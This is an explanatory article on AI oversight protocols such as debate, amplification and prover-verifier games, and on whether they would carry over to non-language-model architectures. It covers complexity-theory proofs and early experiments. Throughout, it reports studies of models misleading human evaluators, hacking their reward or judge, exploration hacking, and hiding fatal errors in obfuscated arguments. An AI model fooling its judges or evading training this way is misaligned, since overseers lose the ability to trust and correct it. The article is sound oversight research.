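# Debate, amplification and other AI oversight protocols: would they survive a change of AI architecture?

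## What the oversight protocols ask of a model

Developers train many AI systems on human judgement. A person scores a system's answers, or picks the better of two, and training makes well-rated answers more likely. This works only while the person can tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers designed oversight protocols for cases where the person cannot. An oversight protocol is a set of rules for turning the judgements of a limited judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, into a training signal for a more capable model. The best known are debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, and full descriptions of all three appeared in 2018. Their rules contain nothing about the model's inner workings, so in principle they could outlast language models, the kind of AI on which researchers now mostly test them.

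A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and training adjusts them. A language model takes in text and predicts how it continues. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and in doing so learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. In fine-tuning, developers train it further for particular tasks, on much less data. Some fine-tuning is supervised learning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Some is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Reinforcement learning is older than language models and has also been used to train game-playing programs and simulated robots, but it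 always needs someone or something to supply the reward.

### When the judge cannot tell

In Go, the rules supply the reward. Most useful work has no such formula, so people have to judge it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes some tasks as "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can neither do these tasks nor take in enough of them to judge another's attempt. Developers could wait for the results, but that takes years. They therefore tend to use a proxy, something measurable that usually accompanies what they want, but optimising hard for the proxy makes it a poor guide to what they want. Paul Christiano's example in Arbital's *Scalable AI control* is a world-class party planner trained on a client's approval, which would have to produce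 plans that look good to the client, whether or not the party would be any good.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They usually gave people three to ten minutes to check a language model's answers before and after fine-tuning on human feedback. The fine-tuning unintentionally made the model more persuasive without making it better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming problems.

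Using an AI judge does not remove the difficulty. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the only judge. The rewards kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell. This is usually called reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit systematic errors in whatever supplies its reward. When a judge supplies the reward, a narrower term is judge hacking, which means learning to win the judge's approval without giving better answers.

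### The rules of the protocols

Debate is a game for two AI debaters and a judge, described in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and reinforcement learning trains each to win as often as it can. One model can play both sides.

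Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, Bob answers Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it is warm. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument down to a statement that the judge can assess, without listing everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali. Similarly, a single game between two strong Go players follows one path through an enormous tree of possible moves, but an amateur can still tell from it who is probably better. In theory, perfect debaters can settle far harder questions this way than the judge could check alone. In practice, the scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues called empirical.

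Kenton and colleagues trained models on a simpler form of debate. One copy of the model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, a second copy argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker language model votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six votes favour the solution, the first copy receives a reward of 0.75 and the second receives 0.25.

Amplification starts with a question that is too hard for a person to answer alone but that the person can break into parts. In Christiano and colleagues' version, the person poses a subquestion, a copy of the model answers it, and this repeats a fixed number of times. The person then combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question. The model trains on the question and the combined answer so that it learns to answer directly, a step called distillation. The loop then repeats with the improved model. At first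 the model answers at random, so the person works unaided and can answer only easy questions. Once the model has learned those answers, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder questions. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. If all goes well, the trained model approximates the answers of an exponentially large team of people. It need not work the way such a team would, because the decomposition is used only to produce training data.

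*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling. In ordinary reward modelling, a user's feedback trains a reward model to predict how the user would score an outcome, and the reward model's scores then train an agent by reinforcement learning. In the recursive version, agents trained in earlier rounds help the user evaluate the next agent. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, for example, reading every draft would take the user far too long, so assistant agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop to help the user judge the novel. Each assistant has a narrower task than the novelist, and the user has already trained it by reward modelling. The scheme assumes that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. The paper classes the scheme as a form of amplification that uses reward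 modelling instead of imitation, and leaves open whether small mistakes by early agents grow into large mistakes in later ones.

Two related protocols are weak-to-strong generalization and process supervision. In the first, a strong model trains on a weaker supervisor's labels and outperforms that supervisor. *EnsemW2S* (2024), for instance, combines several weak models into one better supervisor for a stronger student. Process supervision rewards the steps a model takes to reach an answer rather than the answer itself. In recursive reward modelling, feedback on the model's reasoning is optional. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) quotes the method's designers, who warn that such feedback may be hard to give when the model is hard to interpret.

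### The claim of independence

Irving and colleagues wrote that "using debate does not restrict the structure of the agents". They compared debate with AlphaZero, the program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero's training procedure searches the branching tree of possible moves, but its neural networks are not structured like that tree. Similarly, a debater need not contain anything that resembles a debate. Irving and colleagues wanted this freedom because if a safe method forced developers to use a weaker design, developers who skipped the method would have the better product.

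In *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides that predates the debate protocol, Christiano (2017) called for methods that produce "aligned versions of whatever AI systems actually work", nearly as efficient as the originals, and that continue to work as the ingredients of AI improve. He warned that without such methods, there is an incentive to skimp on alignment. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary that Christiano endorsed, describes the aim as assistants that can compete with unaligned alternatives. Leike and colleagues framed their own scheme in terms of deep neural networks but wrote that most of it did not inherently rely on them.

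All of these statements are about design. They were made without a second kind of AI on which to test the protocols, and they came with conditions. In slides, Christiano described alignment as a "different problem for each possible AI", worked through the case of model-free reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error, without a learned model of how the world responds), and noted that anything else needs more work. On Arbital, Christiano argued that we can only ask whether a method scales with a particular kind of progress, and that the foreseeable kinds were faster computers, better optimisation and richer classes of model. One version of the analysis assumed that reinforcement learning, broadly understood, would stay dominant, which Christiano thought "plausible though unlikely". Hubinger limited all eleven proposals in the comparison to the machine learning of the time.

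So the 2018 claim means only that a developer can replace one neural network with another that learns from rewards and leave the rules of debate as they are. Some variants of debate lack even this flexibility. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater read the other's activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its output, and Hubinger's version gives the debaters tools for inspecting each other's internals. Engineers would have to rebuild such tools for a different kind of model.

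### What would count as a successor

A successor paradigm is a way of building the most capable AI systems other than pretraining a language model and then fine-tuning it. A bigger language model does not qualify, nor does a new network design trained on text in the same two stages. Candidates include agents trained by reinforcement learning without pretraining on text, world models that predict video or other sensor data, systems that reason in internal numerical states instead of words, and hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs.

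*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) defines the current paradigm much more broadly, as any approach that scales up computation and data, uses learning and search to turn them into capability, and improves the algorithms for doing so. This definition includes the Go programs and language models, and would include most of the candidates just named. The company expected the paradigm to last because it had a strong record, a head start in expertise and investment, and no mature rival. If the paradigm did change, many of the company's safety plans would "no longer be appropriate". Those plans include amplified oversight, the company's term for using AI systems to help people judge other AI systems.

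That warning is compatible with the claim of independence because the two are about different events. Google DeepMind was considering AI that no longer depended on learning and search at scale, and without learning there is nothing for a judge's verdict to train. Most of the proposed successors do learn, so the warning does little to settle whether the protocols would work on them. That depends on what each protocol needs from the learner.

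### Five hidden requirements

An oversight protocol that doesn't specify a model's architecture can still depend on unstated properties of the model. Five of these properties matter most if the architecture changes.

The model must be trainable on a reward computed from its outputs. Debate and recursive reward modelling use such a reward directly. Amplification, in its simplest form, trains on example answers instead, though its designers expected to replace these with a learned reward in many applications. A hand-written expert system doesn't meet the requirement because it has no weights for a judge's verdict to change. Hubinger pointed out that debate, which has a person in the loop, has to learn from far fewer examples than systems that learn Go or StarCraft by self-play, which can produce as many games as they need. Training another model to predict the judge's verdicts eases the shortage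 but adds another learned component between the person and the reward.

The judge must also be able to understand the outputs. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics unknown to the judge. The debaters narrow it down to one inference from three agreed premises, which the judge can check without knowing what half the words mean because the premises are sentences with a visible logical form. The outputs need not be language, and in the first debate experiment they were single pixels from images of handwritten digits. But Irving called natural language the most important domain, because people use it for abstract and moral concepts, in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). The requirement applies only to what the debaters say. Kenton and colleagues let their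 model reason in private before each turn and showed the judge only the final response. A system with unreadable internal reasoning could still meet this requirement if it could state its case in terms that the judge follows.

The early papers and present practice differ most on how skilled a model must be at the start. Irving and colleagues described debaters that begin at random and improve together, since each need only beat an equally poor opponent. Christiano and colleagues also began with a random model, but their tasks were small algorithmic puzzles and a hand-written program stood in for the person. For realistic tasks, they noted, imitating the person's part "might require (for example) a high-quality language model". A random start works in Go because the rules can score any game, however bad, but a human judge would have no basis for choosing between two random text generators.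 *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate, assumes a pretrained model that debate then fine-tunes. Kenton and colleagues used a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, and it started only slightly below the judge's own score of about 66% on the problems. Pretraining may supply useful concepts as well as skill. Leike and colleagues thought that agents competent in the wider world might already have concepts close to human intentions, so that people could teach them what they want with less feedback. They also warned that agents without human-like biases in how they learn might solve tasks in surprising ways.

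Training must bring the models close to best play. The argument that debate rewards honesty applies at an equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory to explain why self-play should reach one. They described a cycle that might occur instead, in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies, and then one starts lying again and wins. In Kenton and colleagues' work, a critic with no word limit wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Buhl and colleagues worried most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training will not reinforce them. Nobody yet knows how to rule this out, and they strongly expected that doing so would take new techniques for examining the model's internals. If they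 are right, the argument for relying on a protocol will depend on those internals even when the protocol's rules don't mention them.

Finally, what the model learns in training must persist in use. After training, developers can skip the debate and take the model's first answer, and a model trained by amplification answers without breaking the question into parts, so users rely on habits formed in training. Irving and colleagues did not present debate as a solution for models that behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training the model by debate for as long as it is in use, which helps only where a few mistakes do little damage. The requirement would be harder to meet for a system that learned a great deal while in use. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, such learning could change a model's abilities and tendencies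 enough to undo its safety training. In 2025 Google DeepMind set the problem aside, partly because the necessary reasoning ability might never arise "without significant architectural innovation", but a successor paradigm could bring such innovation.

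## Proofs that place no limits on how the model works

The oldest evidence for debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Its theorems treat each debater as a function that receives and sends messages. The mathematics is the same whether a language model, a symbolic program or a machine that nobody has built yet computes that function. If debate needed only these theorems, a change of architecture would hardly matter, so their assumptions deserve a close look.

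### Best play before a limited judge

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n (such as n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ). NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, filling in a huge sudoku grid may take a very long search, but checking a completed grid is quick. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on turns. A computer can play through every possible game one after another, reusing the same memory, but a proof that the first player wins has to cover every reply the opponent might make.

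Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. If H answers a question q unaided, it can handle the problems in P. If a model may offer a supporting statement x for H to check, the answer is "yes" when some x passes, which gives NP. Irving and colleagues compared this to ordinary reinforcement learning, where the model may find a solution that the person could not, but the person must recognise it as good. An opponent who can reply with y changes the condition to ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), or "there exists a statement by Alice such that, for all replies by Bob, the judge sides with Alice". More turns make a longer formula:

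∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which best play, over polynomially many turns, gives the right answer. The proof is short because, by a textbook result, every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula that alternates "exists" and "for all". In the debate, Alice chooses the value after each "exists" and Bob after each "for all". Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE, but it gave them hope that a judge's own abilities need not limit what the judge can supervise.

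Counting prime numbers, one of their examples, shows how a little judging can settle a large question. Suppose Alice says there are 7 primes up to 16, when there are actually 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to her total. Because her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which.

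| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the halves | True counts | Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

After four splits, the judge only has to check whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. If Alice had said 6 and counted correctly throughout, Bob would have had no false claim to point out. A dispute about how many primes there are up to 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits, would end after 100 splits.

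Only the judge's work shrinks like this. Alice and Bob both need exact counts over enormous ranges, and the best method Irving and colleagues cited for counting the primes up to 2ⁿ takes about 2^(n/2) steps. The theorem leaves out this work because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real model has, whatever its architecture.

### Errors that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano encountered this gap at OpenAI when they tried debate with human debaters and human judges. *Debate update* (2020) describes how they fixed several kinds of cheating by changing the rules. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. Their rules for AI debaters address this with cross-examination, in which a saved copy of the debater that does not know where the debate went next has to say what the statement meant.

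They found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. To defend a wrong answer, the debater picks a related subclaim that would support it and has about an even chance of being true, argues from that subclaim, and then repeats the process. After enough repetitions, the argument is likely to contain several false claims, and even the debater doesn't know which ones are false.

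Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater can show with a standard test that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge could see through this trick. They were more worried by the physics questions in their trials, where they could build obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones. An honest argument can also be long and fragile, and a dishonest opponent can object that it probably has a flaw somewhere. In some of their honest arguments, the judge would have needed at least 99% confidence in a single small step to side with the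 honest debater.

They concluded that limiting the debaters' computing power shrinks the class of trustworthy answers from PSPACE to roughly those with a written proof that a fast checker can verify, possibly with the help of random choices. This excludes much of what experts know. An expert may trust a concept because of long experience, while the argument that would convince a layperson can have a different structure. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the equivalent for machines, a computation that is short in a form an AI can judge but far too long to write out in a form people can judge. How much the two forms differ depends on the concepts the model has learned. A model trained on human writing presumably shares more of them with its judge than one trained on sensor data does, but this can't be measured for systems that don't yet exist.

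### Repairs for debaters with limited computing power

One repair is to have the debaters write out the computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any single question in one step. In its simplest protocol with cross-examination, Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one supposed mistake and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of T steps, the debaters need time on the order of T log T, and the number of human judgements does not grow with T. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

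People do not always agree, so another version of the protocol allows for random variation in human judgement. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because of a flaw in its methods. She must state how likely a person is to agree about the flaw, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters look at that one study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them agree. This works if a small shift in every judgement changes the chance of a final "yes" by at most K times as much. The number of judgements needed grows with K² and is constant when K is constant. Even with K at 1, the formula in the written protocol gives roughly 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The theorem therefore shows how the number of judgements grows, but shouldn't be used to estimate how many a real debate would need.

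Two of the protocol's requirements matter for a successor to language models. The debaters must be able to write out a chain of reasoning that careful people could, in principle, check from end to end, and to predict what people would say about each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the ability to predict these judgements comes from pretraining and grows during self-play. A system that had never trained on human writing would have to learn it some other way. The theorem counts only the judge's questions to people, so it would leave out whatever resources that learning required.

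Writing everything down also gives up the original attraction of debate, which was to follow one path through an argument too big to write out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to following one path but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice picks a subclaim on which Bob's probability looks wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues from that subclaim until a person judges the last claim. Alice's reward for getting the direction right increases with the size of Bob's error.

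Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among ten and neither debater can tell which it is. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only a tenth. After another round of the same kind, Bob is off by only a hundredth, so Alice gains almost nothing from the error. The general theorem shows that Bob can always produce probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, tell from the truth. The extra computation this takes is limited if each claim has few subclaims, but the bound grows exponentially with their number, and for ten subclaims it includes a factor of about a billion.

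An honest Alice can also lose, because Bob can assign low probabilities to many true subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require her argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. Suppose a claim counts as true when most published studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, one wrong study overturns it and ρ is 50. The protocol rejects true claims along with false ones when they rest on unstable arguments, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

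The first preprint defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected it. Even in the corrected version, the guaranteed reward for honesty can be very small. An honest Alice receives an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate d levels deep, which is 1/4096 when ρ is 4 and d is 5.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. Bob either wins at once by showing that Alice's breakdown is too sensitive, or picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities set by the rules. If Alice falsely claims that two thirds of the studies support a conclusion, a random pick from the studies she counts as support exposes the lie at least a quarter of the time. Over five levels the chance falls to about one in a thousand, so the debate has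 to run several thousand times to catch Alice reliably. By comparison, checking everything would take about 9.5 billion checks with 99 studies or subclaims at each level.

In the 2025 protocol, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee holds on average over many questions. In Li and colleagues' version, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds on every question. They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box. Any further substantial improvement would therefore have to assume something about the human judges rather than the model.

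### What the judge must read, and judges who are wrong

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. For every problem in PSPACE, the number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Alice writes out the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob points to a result that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three of Alice's bits, which comes to 23 bits for a computation with a million operations. But the debaters are again all-powerful, so Bob always knows where the error is and obfuscated arguments can't arise. Every bit also counts equally, however hard it would be for a person to judge.

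All these protocols depend on the judge being right about the one question the debate comes down to. A debater chooses that question, so being right about almost every question isn't enough. A judge who believed that 15 was prime would have let Alice win with a count of 7. A judge who was wrong only about 9 could be fooled too, because Alice could have put the extra prime there.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) analyse this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they show that systematic errors by the judge can let a dishonest debater win. They suggest that juries of varied judges might reduce the risk, but a bias shared by all the jurors would survive the vote. The 2023 theorem allows for random disagreement among people but leaves open what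 happens when people are reliably wrong about some questions. Kenton and colleagues regard judge hacking as the default outcome of debate training even with current models, unless the rules restrict the players.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for a human judge who makes mistakes, with one model and no opponent. The judge asks the model for details and checks them without seeing its internals, rejecting the claim if a check fails and accepting it once enough checks pass. If we can limit how often a check passes a false claim and how often the judge carries out a check wrongly, the theorem caps the chance that the judge ever accepts a false claim, whatever the model does.

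Those limits have to come from the task, and some tasks provide much better ones than others. If a conference schedule has 20 requirements and breaks one of them, a random check misses the conflict 95% of the time. It would take 59 passes in a row to push the risk below 5%, so a reviewer would do better to check all 20. For multiplying large tables of numbers, a classic randomised test catches a wrong result at least half the time, so five passes leave a risk of about 3%, before allowing for human slips. Every extra check also gives the reviewer another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. *How to Avoid Debate (2026)* also removes the opponent, but it treats human judgement as an oracle that makes no mistakes, as the debate theorems do. Neither approach limits what kind of system supplies the answers.

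### From a theorem to a trained model

The theorems compare strategies and don't model learning. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues therefore has to add the claims that training converges on near-best play, that the model explores fully, and that its honesty lasts into use. It also needs a setting that can tolerate occasional errors, because the 2025 theorem allows them on a small share of questions even when everything else goes well.

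The debate papers partly address two of these conditions. In the 2023 scheme, the debate continues after training without people, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. This protects them as long as Bob keeps looking for flaws. In prover-estimator debate, a developer can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded, but only if Bob plays close to the best possible reply, so the developer has to assume part of what they need to show.

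In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models in prover-estimator debate. Both debaters began as copies of a one-billion-parameter model, which is very small by current standards. They debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the prover by reinforcement learning and the estimator by correcting its probabilities directly against the larger models' verdicts. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate from a three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's guesses stayed near 50%. An eight-billion-parameter model did no better in 120 rounds of training, which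 took four days.

Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way reinforcement learning changes a model, and argue that scale isn't the whole explanation. In the main experiment, the prover had about 20 updates, its debates were shallow, and none of the tests involved a deliberately hidden flaw. The models never played well enough to show whether winning the game makes a model honest. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that a model can learn nothing from a correct payoff rule if it can't yet break a question into sensible parts. Developers of a successor would face the same problem if their system started without this skill.

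### Where the model's design comes back in

The 2025 theorem holds for any set of functions that Alice's strategy might come from. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of all language models of a certain architecture and size, but the proof would be the same for a different kind of system. The proof measures Bob's computing power in calls to Alice, so it needs no outside standard of how capable the debaters are.

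But the theorem also requires that some member of that set can answer every subclaim in the honest argument, down to the ones that a person judges. A system could be excellent at a task and still fail this condition if it couldn't break the process behind its answers into statements people understand. The mathematics represents those statements as strings of bits and assumes that the judge can read them.

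Cross-examination also requires independent copies of a debater that don't know what has happened elsewhere in the debate. This is easy with a language model, because the developer can run it again without the earlier messages in its input. Prover-estimator debate has a similar requirement in its last round, where Alice must answer without seeing the rest of the debate. A system that kept learning as it ran, or whose memory couldn't be cleanly reset, would still be a function in the mathematical sense, but its developers would need another way to make it forget the rest of the debate.

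## Early experiments run without language models

In the first experiments, researchers tried the protocols on search programs, small image classifiers and networks that learned puzzles from scratch, because conversational programs were still far below human level in 2018. Later researchers ran the same protocols on language models. The protocols have therefore already moved from one kind of AI to another once, which is a partial test of whether they transfer.

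### A debate in pixels

The first debate experiment, by Irving and colleagues, used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters see the whole image, which is hidden from the judge. One debater names the correct digit and the other names a wrong one. They take turns revealing single pixels until the judge has seen four or six, and the judge then picks whichever of the two digits looks likelier. In OpenAI's account, the full image stands in for information beyond human scale and each pixel for a point in a discussion. Researchers call this setup information asymmetry, because the debaters see evidence that the judge does not. Irving and colleagues used debaters that know more than the judge because debaters that think better than the judge were hard to find.

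The debaters chose pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, without any training. This method tries out many possible continuations of a game (here 10,000 per move) and checks how each would end. The judge was a neural network trained on correctly labelled images to recognise digits from a few random pixels. Irving and colleagues then froze it, so it could not adapt to the debaters.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar not committed | Honest debater wins, liar committed |
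|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column is a demanding measure because the honest debater gets credit for an image only by beating all nine possible lies. Most of the gain still depends on making the liar commit to an answer first. Suppose the image shows a 4. An uncommitted liar can reveal pixels that would fit a 9 or a 7, and wins if the judge's best guess is anything except 4. A liar committed to 9 wins only if the judge finds 9 likelier than 4. Irving and colleagues connect this to the theory of short debates, in which stating a claim in advance reduces the number of arguments the debate has to cover.

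A debater could choose pixels misleadingly but could not fake them. Irving and colleagues regard this as essential, since debating a coin toss is useless if the coin stays hidden. Debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest debater could not point to a black gap where an 8 would have a stroke. Most of the successful lies claimed that another digit was an 8 or a 9, for example that a 5 was an 8.

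Random pixels are a weak baseline. A later rerun, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, compared debate with the usual baseline, consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. The judge saw four of an image's 36 cells, and the images came from three collections, each in two versions. Against a frozen judge, the consultant's answers got worse as its search got stronger, while the debaters' answers stayed about as good. With the strongest search, debate was ahead by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points. But averaging the frozen judge's verdicts over all the ways of picking four cells did almost as well, and debate never beat that average by more than 2.9 points.

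When the judge instead trained on the evidence that the players selected, debate lost its lead. On digits, a judge that could see the claimed answer reached 94.4% with consultancy and 94.1% with the best form of debate. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* attributes debate's earlier lead mainly to the opponent keeping the first player away from rare combinations of cells that fool an untrained judge. Much of the 2018 gain may therefore have had little to do with the argument from complexity theory. But images are an unusually easy test, because random cells usually indicate the right digit, whereas random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it.

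Irving and colleagues had deliberately not trained the judge during the game, because that requires the right answers, which people would lack on the questions debate is meant for. The rerun did train the judge, on the grounds that the theorems assume a judge limited only in computing power, so an experiment with an easily fooled judge tests something else. Both objections are fair, and an experiment on a toy problem can't meet both.

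### Debaters that learn

A search program has no weights to adjust, so it can test the rules of debate but not training through debate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) reports a later experiment in which Kovařík used debate to train an image classifier. The classifier guessed a digit, two debaters argued about the guess, and the classifier's weights moved towards the guess only if the guess won. Training was stable, and the classifier never saw the true labels, although the judge had seen them. The debaters searched so little that random moves would probably have worked about as well.

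Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, trained every part of the system, using the hospital records of 18,585 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each patient's condition is a list of 44 measurements, and each treatment is one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Two small networks argue for rival treatments by revealing three measurements each. A judge network sees only those six and decides which treatment they justify better. The result feeds into the reward for another network, which chooses treatments:

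reward = (1 − λ) × clinical reward + λ × debate reward

The clinical reward depends on whether the patient survives and how well their organs are working. The parameter λ sets how much of the network's training signal comes from debate, from none at 0 to all of it at 1.

Given six random measurements, the judge preferred the clinician's treatment to a random alternative 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When a trained debater picked all six to support the clinician's treatment, this rose to nearly 90%. That result shows only that the debater could make a good case, since nobody argued the other side. For a harder test, Sukovic and Radanovic trained a new opponent to overturn the verdict and let it choose three of the six measurements. The judge then preferred the clinician's treatment about 85% of the time if the debater defending it had practised against an opponent, but only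 38% of the time if that debater had learned to persuade the judge unopposed.

This is good evidence that competition between learners can produce arguments that withstand attack, even without language. It is weaker evidence about medicine, because Sukovic and Radanovic assumed that a human judge would always prefer what the clinician did, and they estimated the effect of the new treatment choices from old records. By those estimates, treatment networks trained with debate performed about as well as networks whose judge saw all 44 measurements, though the latter gained an advantage as λ increased.

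### A judge that learns too

The sepsis judge stayed fixed while the debaters trained. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier and a more powerful prover together. The verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover tries to get a "yes" whatever the truth is. The goal is a verifier that the right prover can always convince when the answer is yes, but no prover can convince when the answer is no.

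Whether this works depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can learn to extract any information in the prover's messages, so the prover does best by sending uninformative ones. If the verifier commits first, before it sees the question, it needs a rule that works against any prover. Anil and colleagues proved that the equilibria of this version of the game are exactly the reliable rules. If both choose at once, a reliable rule is still an equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover.

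In the simplest task, the prover sees a single bit, 0 or 1, and sends one of 16 symbols. One symbol is available only when the bit is 1, and the verifier learned to accept only that symbol. In the second task, the verifier has to name the colour of the one plus sign in a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares. The verifier can process only part of the grid, so the prover tells it where to look. When the plus was not the colour the prover wanted the verifier to report, the prover learned to send the location of the most convincing patch, and the verifier learned to reject it.

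A verifier could score well just by learning one prover's habits. To rule this out, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and then either kept training the prover or adjusted its messages directly to make the verifier answer "yes". The verifier's precision, the share of its "yes" answers that were right, stayed at 99% or higher on both tasks. Precision fell to zero for a verifier trained with a purely helpful prover, because its training had never rewarded it for checking anything.

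The two networks learned their own signals, so the method does not need a shared language at the start, though training the verifier requires correct answers. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) later applied the game to language models, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) did so with a variant.

### Amplification on puzzles

Christiano and colleagues tried amplification on five kinds of algorithmic puzzle. One is to work out where an item ends up when a rule for shuffling 64 items is applied up to 63 times. Another is to find the distance between two points in a network of one-way links, and a third is to find the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables. A hand-written program stood in for the person. To find where an item goes after 40 shuffles, the program asks the model where the item is after 20, and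 then where an item in that position goes after 20 more. It can look up the effect of a single shuffle.

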